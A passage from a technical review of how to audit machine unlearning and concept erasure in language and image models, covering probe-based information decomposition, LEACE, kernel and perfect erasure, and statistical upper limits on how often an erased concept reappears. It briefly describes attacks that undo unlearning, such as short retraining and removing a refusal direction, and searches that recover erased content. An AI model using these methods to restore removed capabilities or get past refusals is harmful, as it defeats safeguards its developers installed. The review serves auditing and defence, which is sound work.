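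### Probing a language model after unlearning

For language models, "unlearning" often means forgetting particular training texts rather than a whole concept. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested five unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took texts from two benchmarks, TOFU (profiles of 200 invented authors, some of which the model has to forget) and MUSE (BBC news articles and material about Harry Potter). After all the major methods, linear probes could still predict from the activations whether a text belonged to the set that the model should have forgotten.

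To find out how much of this information came from the original model, Goel and colleagues compared its activations, B, with the edited model's activations, U, for the same texts. They split the information about Y into parts:

I(Y;B) = unlearned + residual,

I(Y;U) = new + residual.

The residual part is information in both models, the unlearned part is information only in the original, and the new part is information only in the edited model. Estimating the residual involves training one linear probe on B and one on U, with a penalty whenever the two give different probabilities for the same text. The estimate is the entropy of the label minus the probes' average loss.

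The table shows the results for the Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely the edited model resembles one trained without the forgotten texts. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on those texts with ordinary training on the others. NPO and SimNPO train the model to make the old answers less likely, and RMU changes its internal representations.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
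|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the texts | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

If the two labels are equally common, 0.41 bits means the best possible classifier would be right at least 70 per cent of the time. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two models. Forget quality sometimes ranked them differently. For the Gemma model, forget quality was higher for NPO (0.73) than for RMU (0.56), although NPO left 0.23 bits and RMU left 0.07.

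The sums in the last column should all equal I(Y;B), which depends only on the original model and so can't change with the unlearning method. But they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so at least one is off by 0.13 bits or more. The MUSE results are also surprisingly similar to the TOFU results, given how different the texts are. All fifteen residual figures differ from their TOFU counterparts by exactly 0.01 bits.

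There is a mistake in the theory too. To connect a probe's error rate with information, Goel and colleagues cite Fano's inequality in the form

error ≥ [H(Y) − I(Y;Z) − log 2] / log 2,

where Z stands for the activations. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(Y) is log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and the formula says only that the error rate can't be negative. Their conclusion, that a low error proves information is present, is still correct. It follows from the version given earlier, in which the information is at least 1 − h(e).

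Goel and colleagues also tested whether residual knowledge predicts how easily an attacker can undo the unlearning. One attack briefly retrains the model on harmless texts, and another removes a direction in the activations associated with refusing to answer. Across models and methods, residual knowledge correlated with attack success at 0.60 to 0.71 for retraining and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data had lower correlations, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. Residual knowledge thus accounts for between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in attack success. Some of that may reflect how much each method changes the model, since a larger change could both lower residual knowledge and make the model harder to restore.

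### Could a score near zero be a certificate?

Goel and colleagues suggest that as the residual approaches zero, it could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning", but they also acknowledge that they can't give certified guarantees and that their estimate is a lower bound. A high score on texts the probes haven't seen is good evidence that information remains, provided the two probes agree. Training penalises disagreement but doesn't rule it out, so a small excess is possible. A low score may just mean that linear probes were too weak to find the information.

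Even a residual of exactly zero would not certify removal, because the residual doesn't measure the new part of I(Y;U). Suppose the original model's activations contain a clue that matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the edited model's contain a different clue that is also right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Every combination of the two clues then occurs, so if a probe on the original model and a probe on the edited one must always agree, both have to ignore the clues, and the residual is zero. Yet the edited model's activations contain 0.53 bits about the label, and a probe trained on them alone would be right 90 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore also train a probe on the edited model without requiring it to agree with a probe on the original.

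The paper also proposes that the deployed model decline to answer when both probes indicate with high confidence that a question concerns forgotten material. This raised the forget quality of the RMU-edited Llama model from 0.72 to 0.83. But one probe needs the original model's activations for every question, so the developer would have to keep running the model that still contains the data.

### When a probe raises a false alarm

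A probe can also find information that has nothing to do with what the model learned. If a text mentions an author's name, and the name reveals whether the profile was in the forget set, a probe might detect the name in the activations of a model that never saw the profile. The retrained model in the table is a control for this, and its score of 0.002 bits suggests that the probes were not just detecting names. The image tests in the previous section had no retrained model for comparison.

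Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how general the problem is. They consider BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. Let S be the sentence, R its activations and T any label. Since the network computes R from S, the data processing inequality gives I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can also compute S from R, so the reverse inequality holds and

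I(T;R) = I(T;S).

The assumption that the network gives different sentences different lists of numbers is mild, because there are far more possible lists than sentences, although Pimentel and colleagues ignore the rounding that computers introduce. If the assumption holds, a perfect probe would measure how much the sentence reveals about the label and nothing about the network. The same is true for a network with random weights, as long as it also gives different sentences different lists.

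In the airplane test, the prompt determines the label. A text encoder gives different numbers for "airplane" and "object", so a perfect probe on the encoder would find the full bit of information about the label in the original model, in an edited model that never generates an airplane, and in a model that was never trained on images of airplanes. Finding information in an early layer shows only that later layers could use it.

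Pimentel and colleagues recommend measuring how much information the activations add to a simpler source. In one experiment, they predicted each word's part of speech from BERT and from fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For English, the initial uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT added 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText, which is impossible if BERT's activations determine the word. The probes must have missed some of the information in BERT's activations, even though Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

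They conclude that anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the strongest probe available. Other researchers prefer simple probes because a strong one might learn the task by itself. In an erasure audit, a simple probe is useful for estimating how easily the rest of the network could use the information, which is a matter of usable information rather than mutual information.

### What LEACE proves

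In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a concept linearly guarded if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a classifier that ignores the activations and always returns the same answer. They prove that a concept is linearly guarded if and only if the activations have the same mean for every value of its label. The theorem holds for cross-entropy and every other non-negative loss that is convex in the classifier's score.

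A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its average score within a class equals its score at the class mean. If the classes have the same mean, they therefore have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that average score, so giving every input that score would not increase the loss. Conversely, if the means differ, a constant classifier can lower its cross-entropy loss by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

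The theorem leads to a formula for erasing a concept from activations x with mean μ:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two classes whose means differ by δ, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

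Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit of the form Px + b that guards the concept changes the activations less in mean squared distance. This holds for any distance defined by an inner product.

The earlier example with gender and profession scores shows what the formula does. Suppose the four people in it make up the whole dataset.

| Gender | Scores before | Scores after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
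| A | (1, 0.5) | (−0.23, 0.35) |
| A | (3, 0.5) | (0.23, 0.15) |
| B | (−1, −0.5) | (1.15, −0.23) |
| B | (−3, 0.5) | (−1.15, 0.73) |

Both groups now have the mean (0, 0.25), so the edit has linearly guarded gender. But the absolute value of the gender score still distinguishes the groups, because it is 0.23 in one and 1.15 in the other.

### A full bit that linear classifiers can't use

In an even simpler case, a layer has two independent activations, F and G, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label C is 1 when the activations are equal, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and 0 when they differ, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so no linear classifier can achieve a loss below 1 bit, and the LEACE formula leaves the activations unchanged. Yet F and G together determine the label, so I(C;F,G) is 1 bit.

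The theorem applies to loss, and accuracy can give a different result. A linear classifier that outputs 1 only for (1, 1) is right in three cases out of four. This 75 per cent accuracy proves that the activations contain at least 0.19 bits of information about the concept, while the best linear loss suggests that they contain none. A tester who uses linear probes should therefore report both loss and accuracy.

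One more layer is enough to extract the whole bit. The sum

max(0, F + G) + max(0, −F − G)

equals 2 when C is 1 and 0 when C is 0, and each of its two terms is an ordinary unit in a neural network.

Even a final layer with no such units can reveal the concept. A language model ends by giving every word in its vocabulary a score, which is a linear function of the activations, and turning the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show what can go wrong. In the example above, let four words have the scores

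F + G, −F + G, −F − G and F − G.

For the activations (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the word with the score F + G is the most likely. Each of the other three pairs of activations makes a different word the most likely. Scaling up the scores brings that word's probability as close to 1 as one likes. The model's choice of word therefore reveals both F and G, and so the label, even though a linear classifier's loss on the activations can't go below 1 bit. Like decrypting a message, the extra calculation makes existing information usable without adding any.

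Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that a concept hidden from linear classifiers can't leak through a final choice between two answers, if the classifiers used to recover the concept can return only two fixed probabilities. With more answers, it did leak in their experiments. They removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, using a method that protects against linear classifiers, then trained a softmax layer to reveal gender through its choice of class. With 4 to 8 classes, the layer recovered almost all the information about gender. An ordinary classifier, which isn't trained to leak, may leak much less. In their tests with two professions, classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked less about gender than ones trained to reveal it.

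### Protection against one kernel

Kernel methods extend linear erasure to some non-linear classifiers by transforming the activations into a larger set of features and applying linear methods to those. A polynomial kernel of degree 2, for example, includes products such as FG, so a linear classifier on its features would find the label in the example above.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether erasing a concept from one kernel's features also prevents other classifiers from predicting it. They tried to remove information about whether a word was associated with men or women from the lists of numbers that represent words. They found the direction to delete among the kernel's features, then trained a small network to produce altered word representations in the original format. Before erasure, classifiers using each kernel could predict gender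 with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues erased a concept using a polynomial kernel, and a classifier with exactly the same kernel was then right 59 per cent of the time on average. A classifier whose polynomial kernel had different settings was right 98 per cent of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel they used for the erasure. Combining several kernels for the erasure did not help.

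They explain that even changing a kernel's settings changes the features, so deleting a direction from one set does not necessarily remove it from another. Converting back to the original format was also approximate, which may have made the results somewhat worse. Another measure of success, the association between men's and women's names and the names of scientific and artistic fields, did not reveal the failure. It fell by about half for every kernel, including the linear one, although the neural network could still predict gender almost perfectly.

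### The price of perfect erasure

A stronger goal is to remove all mutual information, so that no classifier of any kind can succeed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much other information can survive. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the representation after erasure, which depends on A only through X. If I(Z;A) is zero, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A).

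The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs with more than one concept label. X then determines the label A, so H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A), and perfect erasure removes at least as much information as the concept contains. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, that minimum is 1 bit.

Suppose there are four equally common vectors, two for men and two for women, which together carry 2 bits of information. If we pair each man's vector with a woman's and replace both with one new vector, different for each pair, we remove gender completely and keep 1 bit, the most possible. The same method works whenever both groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order.

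A randomised rule can reach the limit even when the probabilities differ in more than order. The paper's claim that the limit is then out of reach holds only for fixed rules. Suppose the men's vectors have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the women's 0.9 and 0.1. Let the new representation have three values, a, b and c, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the men's vectors always becomes a, and the other becomes b or c. The women's common vector becomes a or b, and their rare one becomes c. With suitable random choices, both groups produce a, b and c equally often, so the new representation reveals nothing about gender. Anyone who knows the gender can still work out the original vector, so the erasure has kept all of H(X|A).

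The limit concerns the number of bits, not whether they are useful. Any pairing of equally common vectors keeps the same amount of information, even one that puts a surgeon's biography together with a dancer's, which a classifier for professions would then have trouble separating. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the exact probabilities. For real data, the paper estimates them from samples, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

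An edit that reaches the limit, preserving as much other information as possible, has a further drawback for anyone who wants a concept to stay erased. The edited version Z and the label A together determine the original X, so an attacker who knows the label and the edit rule can restore X exactly. In a generative model, the prompt may supply the label.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) extends the approach to continuous representations. It takes each group separately and repeatedly rotates the data and adjusts each coordinate to follow a normal distribution, until all the groups match the same multidimensional normal distribution. Every step is reversible. The method first aligns the groups' medians, which favours pairing representations that differ mainly by a constant shift. This makes the pairing less arbitrary, because language models often seem to represent a concept as a shift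 in one direction.

The right transformation for a new input depends on the input's group. Saillenfest's theory assumes a perfect predictor of the group, but it also assumes that any representation can occur in any group, which makes a perfect predictor impossible. Saillenfest acknowledges that real groups overlap, treats the perfect predictor as an idealisation, and gives no guarantee that the groups' distributions will match when the predictor makes mistakes.

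In experiments on four collections of text representations, MUtE reduced the accuracy of non-linear probes to about that of always guessing the most common group. On the biographies, it also lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 80.0 to 70.2 per cent. KRaM, an earlier method, lowered it further, to 51.2 per cent. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) presents KRaM, which trains a network to push apart representations that have the same label. On a collection of tweets, MUtE lowered the equivalent accuracy more than KRaM did, from 75.8 to 71.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 for KRaM.

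One of Saillenfest's results suggests that some gender information survived erasure in the representations of the biographies. If the new representations were independent of gender, any classifier that used them would predict each profession equally often for men and women. The measured gap should then have been close to zero, but it fell only from 0.57 to 0.39. With about 98,000 test biographies, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Unless the two tests used differently composed samples, the profession classifier used information that the gender probes had missed.

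### From one layer to the output

A proof that one layer is exactly independent of the label can extend to the model's outputs, but only if all the prompt information that affects the output passes through that layer. The data processing inequality then guarantees that the output contains no information about the label. Image models rarely meet this condition. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention feeds the prompt's vectors, one for each word or part of a word, into many layers at every denoising step. A proof would have to cover all the vectors together, because if F were in one vector and G in another, each vector alone would be independent of C, but the pair would reveal it.

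Linear guardedness does not carry over to later layers, even when there is only one path. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network can't use a concept if no classifier in a family that is expressive enough relative to the network can predict it, but linear classifiers are much less expressive than a deep network. They therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, so that whenever a layer makes the concept linearly readable, the next edit removes it. They argue that this may be enough, because networks seem to represent many features linearly. In the word experiment, however, a small neural network could still recover gender after linear erasure.

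Scrubbing every layer can also leave the whole bit in place. In the earlier example, the two units max(0, F + G) and max(0, −F − G) have the values (2, 0) or (0, 2) when C is 1, and (0, 0) when C is 0. A linear classifier can now predict the label from these values. LEACE changes them to (1.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 1.5) when C is 1, and to (0.5, 0.5) when C is 0. Both classes then have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the layer is linearly guarded again. But the two values are still equal only when C is 0. A final softmax layer could output one word when the first value is much larger, another when the second is, and a third when they are equal. The generated text would then reveal the label every time, even though every layer had passed the linear test.

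## Can sampling put an upper limit on how often the concept still appears?

A sample of pictures can't establish that I(C;X) is small, because almost every picture the model generates is new and nothing certain about the rest can be learned from the sample. A detector removes this obstacle by reducing each picture to one of two answers, "airplane" or "no airplane". If the tester fixes the detector and the prompt distribution in advance, the only unknown is p, the chance that the detector reports an airplane. The tester can then use a sample to put an upper limit on p, just as coin flips can put an upper limit on the chance that a biased coin lands heads.

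Suppose the edited model generates 500 independent images from airplane prompts, and the detector finds no airplane in any of them. The probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.006.

If the detection rate p were above 0.6 per cent, a run of 500 images without a detection would happen less than one time in twenty. The tester can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is at most 0.6 per cent for those prompts and that detector. For zero detections in n images, the limit is about 3/n.

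When there are some detections, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding limit, which is about 2.1 per cent for 5 detections in 500 images. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses this method to put an upper limit on how often a language model reveals supposedly forgotten information in answer to a given prompt. The method requires no assumptions about the distribution of answers. The paper also gives a limit for detectors that return a score instead of a yes or no, but it is much looser, with a margin alone of 5.5 percentage points for 500 samples.

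FADE's result of zero detections for ten erased objects is based on 50 pictures per object. If the pictures count as independent samples, the average rate over the ten objects is at most 0.6 per cent, but the rate for any one object could be as high as 5.8 per cent.

Even at a low detection rate, the concept can still appear if people use the model often. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, someone who generates a hundred pictures has a 45 per cent chance of at least one detection. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this risk for language models by the average score of the most revealing of k answers. This average rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods and settings they tested.

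### One detector and four prompts

Zhu calculated such limits for real edited models, with 1,500 pictures per model. Two detectors examined the same pictures, and the table shows the percentage that each flagged for nudity, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and the other detector classifies the picture as a whole. Safe Latent Diffusion steers sampling away from nudity without changing the model's weights.

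| Model | NudeNet | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 (86.5–89.8) | 44.3 (41.7–46.8) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5 (83.7–87.3) | 43.1 (40.6–45.7) |
| UCE | 16.4 (14.6–18.4) | 20.2 (18.2–22.3) |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 9.8 (8.3–11.4) | 3.5 (2.7–4.6) |

For three of the four models, the two intervals don't overlap. Each interval is correct for its own detector, but neither gives the rate at which a person would see nudity. All the pictures came from four explicit prompts, so the intervals don't apply to prompts worded differently.

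To get from detections to actual cases, let s be the share of real cases that the detector finds and f the share of other pictures that it flags by mistake. If the concept is truly present in a fraction π of pictures, the detection rate is d = sπ + f(1 − π), and therefore

π = (d − f) / (s − f).

Zhu tried values of s from 0.90 to 0.98 and of f from 0.01 to 0.05. Under these values, UCE's 16.4 per cent corresponds to a true rate between 12.3 and 17.3 per cent. For RECE, which NudeNet flagged in 1.4 per cent of pictures, the true rate would be between 0 and 0.45 per cent, so most or all of those detections could be mistakes. An upper limit needs only s, because π cannot exceed d/s. For example, if the detector finds half the airplanes, the limit doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. But s has to be correct for the edited model's pictures, and detectors can do much worse on those than on ordinary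 ones.

Very low limits require very large samples. Showing that a detector would flag at most one picture in a million takes about three million pictures without a detection. Zhu suggests steering the denoising so that the concept appears often, then weighting each picture to correct for the steering. In a two-dimensional toy model, this gave an estimate of about 3 in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Zhu has not shown that the method works for a full-size image model. The method also produces an estimate, not an upper limit, and the estimate could be far too low if the steering finds only some of the ways the concept can appear.

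### Testing a neighbourhood of the concept

A tester could sample from a region around a list of prompts instead of from the list itself. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) proposes a certificate based on this kind of sampling, which gives a proved upper limit on how often the concept remains, with a stated confidence level.

They were motivated by the fact that an attack's success rate depends on how long the attacker searches. They edited SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, to remove sexual content, and ran three automatic attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. With Erased Stable Diffusion as the editing method, the success rate rose from 0 per cent at the smallest budget to 8 per cent at the largest. With UCE, it rose from 0 to 65 per cent and was still rising at the largest budget.

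The certificate starts from the text embedding, the list of numbers into which the text encoder turns a prompt. If x_c is the embedding of a prompt that contains the concept, the neighbourhood is

S = { x_c + U α : ‖α‖ ≤ r }.

The columns of U are directions related to the concept, α sets how far to move along each, and r is the greatest distance allowed. The tester also chooses a probability distribution over this neighbourhood. The target quantity is the probability that the edited model draws the concept when given a random embedding from that distribution and random starting noise.

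In the experiments, U is a single direction. Mansi and colleagues find it by training a linear classifier to distinguish embeddings of concept prompts from those of unrelated prompts. They then move the embeddings of 600 prompts per concept back and forth along that direction, so each concept's neighbourhood consists of 600 short parallel lines.

Two more classifiers check the results. The first tests whether the shifted embedding still contains the concept. If it does, the edited model generates a picture from the embedding, and the second classifier tests whether the picture shows the concept.

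### The theorem and its proof

Let F be the event that the shifted embedding no longer contains the concept, and A the event that the picture shows it. Then

P(A) = P(F) P(A|F) + P(not F) P(A|not F) ≤ P(F) + P(A|not F).

The inequality replaces P(A|F) and P(not F) with 1, the largest value either can have. In effect, the tester counts every embedding that has lost the concept as a failure of the edit.

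The tester can't directly observe either probability on the right, but can observe how often the classifiers report these events. A classifier's reported rate differs from the true rate by at most its error rate, because each mistake changes the count by one. The limit is therefore the sum of the two reported rates and the two error rates.

All four come from samples, so each needs a margin. Hoeffding's inequality supplies it. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by m or more is at most

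exp(−2nm²).

A margin of 0.005 with a failure probability of 0.001 requires 138,156 measurements, and a margin of 0.015 with a failure probability of 0.004 requires about 12,270. The probability that at least one of the four margins fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, which is 1 per cent here, so the theorem holds with 99 per cent confidence.

Mansi and colleagues work through an example with violence as the concept and SDXL-Turbo, a larger fast image model, before any edit.

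| Quantity | Measured | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings in which the classifier no longer finds the concept | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Pictures in which the classifier finds the concept | 0.158 | 0.015 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 |
| Error rate of the picture classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 |

The two reported rates add up to 42.6 per cent. The error rates and margins add another 31.1 percentage points, so with 99 per cent confidence the model draws violence at most 73.7 per cent of the time.

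The embeddings and their classifier contribute 0.412 of this total, more than half, regardless of what the model generates. An edit that eliminated every detection of violence would lower the limit only to 0.579 if the other terms stayed the same.

The proof also has a gap, because P(A|not F) concerns embeddings that really contain the concept, while the measured 0.158 concerns embeddings that the classifier accepted. Redefining F as "the classifier rejects the embedding" closes the gap. The tester observes this event directly, so the limit no longer includes the embedding classifier's error rate and its margin, and it falls to 0.598.

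A tester could also skip the embedding classifier and generate a picture from every shifted embedding. The limit would then be the picture classifier's detection rate plus its error rate and the two margins. In the example, this limit would be at most 0.325 if rejected embeddings produced detections no more often than accepted ones.

### Comparison with attacks

Mansi and colleagues calculated limits for six erasure methods on both models, covering ten artistic styles, three kinds of harmful content and ten celebrities. They compared the average limit for each group of concepts with the average success rates of three attacks, one of which works only on SD-Turbo. The limit was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of the 36 combinations of method, model and concept group. The table shows the other four, followed by the case with the largest gap and the one with the lowest limit.

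| Method, concepts and model | Limit (%) | Most successful attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, styles, SD-Turbo | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| MACE, harmful content, SD-Turbo | 21.9 | 25.0 |
| MACE, harmful content, SDXL-Turbo | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| CoGFD, styles, SDXL-Turbo | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, celebrities, SD-Turbo | 65.2 | 13.3 |
| UCE, styles, SD-Turbo | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The four exceptions don't contradict the theorem, because it limits an average over randomly shifted embeddings of ordinary prompts, not an attack success rate. An attacker chooses prompts that work, and those may lie far from the 600 lines. Mansi and colleagues note that many successful prompts were strings of word fragments with no clear meaning, and suggest that training the direction on such prompts might help.

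An attacker could produce the concept more often than the limit without leaving the neighbourhood, because the limit applies only to the average over embeddings. If one embedding in a hundred always produced the concept and the rest never did, the average would be 1 per cent, but an attacker who found such an embedding would succeed every time. Mansi and colleagues describe their limit as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood, but that would require a limit on the worst case.

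They are also wrong to infer from the large gaps that the attacks missed hidden risk, because an upper limit can be far above the true rate. Selective Synaptic Dampening's 65.2 per cent could mean that celebrities still appear often, or it could come mostly from classifier error and embeddings that lost the concept. The published averages don't separate these terms.

### Do the assumptions hold?

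The choice of distribution also matters within the neighbourhood. Mansi and colleagues draw their shifts near the point where the embedding classifier's label changes, so many of the test embeddings may contain only a faint version of the concept. An ordinary prompt that plainly names the concept could bring it back more often than these embeddings do. The classifier is also probably least reliable near that point, and the correct label is hard to determine because nobody can tell by looking at a shifted embedding whether it still means "violence".

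The picture classifier's error rate has to be correct for the pictures the edited model produces. An error rate measured on other pictures may be too low, even if the classifier recognises each kind of picture equally well in both sets. Suppose it misses 20 per cent of the pictures that show the concept and never raises a false alarm. In a test set where half the pictures show the concept, its error rate is 10 per cent. If the edited model still draws the concept 80 per cent of the time, the classifier detects it in 64 per cent of pictures. Adding the 10 per cent error rate gives 74 per cent, which is below the true rate of 80 per cent.

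A more serious problem is that the 138,156 measurements for each concept come from only 600 prompts, about 230 from each. Mansi and colleagues argue that this is legitimate because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent measurements but not different prompts, and they draw a new random shift for each measurement. Their argument is correct if the claim is only about those 600 prompts. It doesn't extend to other prompts about the same concept, because prompts differ in how readily they bring the concept back, and testing more shifts of the same 600 doesn't show how readily an untested prompt would do so.

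*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that how to treat grouped data depends on the design of the study. Here, the question is whether the 600 prompts are the whole population of interest or a sample from a larger one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model test as a sample from a larger population, and warns against counting repeated answers to one question as independent samples. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations, notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume independent data, so switching to them doesn't help.

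If the prompts are a sample, each contributes one independent number, its own average. With n = 600 and a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's margin is

√(ln(1000) / 1200) = 0.076,

about fifteen times the stated 0.005. The margin of 0.015 becomes 0.068, and the four margins together rise from 0.040 to 0.287. The violence example used 714 prompts. With those as the units, its limit would be about 0.96, which is almost no limit at all.

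Even 600 may be too high. For the styles and celebrities, a language model wrote the prompts by paraphrasing a few templates, such as "An image of" followed by a name. These prompts are probably more alike than requests from 600 users would be.

The lowest limits are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The four margins add up to 0.040, so UCE's limit of 0.051 for artistic styles leaves only 0.011 for all four measured rates. Mansi and colleagues report that their classifiers on SD-Turbo were 94.2 per cent accurate for embeddings and 93.1 per cent for pictures. Those two error rates add up to 0.127, and with the margins they would make any limit at least 0.167, but five of the eighteen limits for SD-Turbo are lower. Either the classifiers were much more accurate for those concepts than they were overall, or the published limits were calculated without part of the formula.

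A simpler test avoids most of these difficulties. The tester draws prompts at random from a stated source, generates one picture from each, and has people check the pictures. If the concept appears in none of 600 pictures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on how often it appears is 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies to new prompts drawn at random from the same source, but not to prompts an attacker finds by searching for those most likely to produce the concept.

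### What certified data removal limits instead

Researchers on machine unlearning also use the word "certified", but for a guarantee about training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare two procedures. One trains a model on all the data and then removes an example's influence. The other trains without that example from the start. Both involve randomness, so each gives a probability distribution over finished models. Removal is ε-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

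e^(−ε) ≤ P(model after removal is in T) / P(model trained without the example is in T) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, and with ε = 1 the probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 2.7. A common relaxation also lets the probabilities differ by a small added amount δ.

A model can have almost the same weights as one retrained without a training example and still reveal that the example was used. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each weight depends on a single training example and is exactly zero if that example is absent. If a removal method leaves that weight tiny but not zero, it still shows that the example was there. Their method adjusts a linear model's weights with a formula that nearly reproduces retraining, and uses random noise introduced during the original training to hide the remaining difference.

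Their proof depends on the simple shape of a linear model's loss. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues avoid that restriction in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) by continuing to train on the remaining data while limiting the size of each update and adding noise. After enough noisy steps, the starting point has little effect on the model, and ordinary training then recovers the lost accuracy. In one test they removed a tenth of the training data from a small image classifier, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The classifier reached 40 per cent accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 per cent for retraining.

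That network had 20,000 parameters, while FLUX has 12 billion, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes larger models harder to handle. They also tested a pretrained network, but trained and unlearned only its last few layers. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes another problem with one version of their method, whose guarantee has to hold for any starting model, even a random one. If a few noisy steps produced nearly the same good model from a random start as from a trained one, they would also train a good model from scratch. This version therefore can't guarantee good performance and also be faster than retraining.

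More recent work has not removed these restrictions. *SoK* (2026), a survey, still describes the complicated loss of deep networks as a key barrier to certified unlearning. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, certify the file that a developer releases, including its rounding errors, but they develop their test of closeness to retraining for a linear final layer on top of a fixed network.

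A data-removal certificate would limit how often a concept appears only if the tester also knew how often a model retrained without certain pictures draws it. If the retrained model drew the concept 2 per cent of the time, a certificate with ε = 1 would guarantee a rate of at most 5.4 per cent plus δ, averaged over the randomness of the removal. But if the retrained model drew it half the time, the certificate would allow the edited model to draw it about 82 per cent of the time, since the chance of a picture without the concept could fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Bogen and colleagues also stress that retraining itself gives no guarantee about outputs.

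Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several language models for the new number of a Polish bus route, 669, which appeared in a news article the models were supposed to have forgotten. One model had been retrained without the article. It returned a meaningless string when they always took the most likely next word, but at least one of 64 random samples gave the correct number. A test that counts such answers would record a leak, although retraining had removed the article completely.
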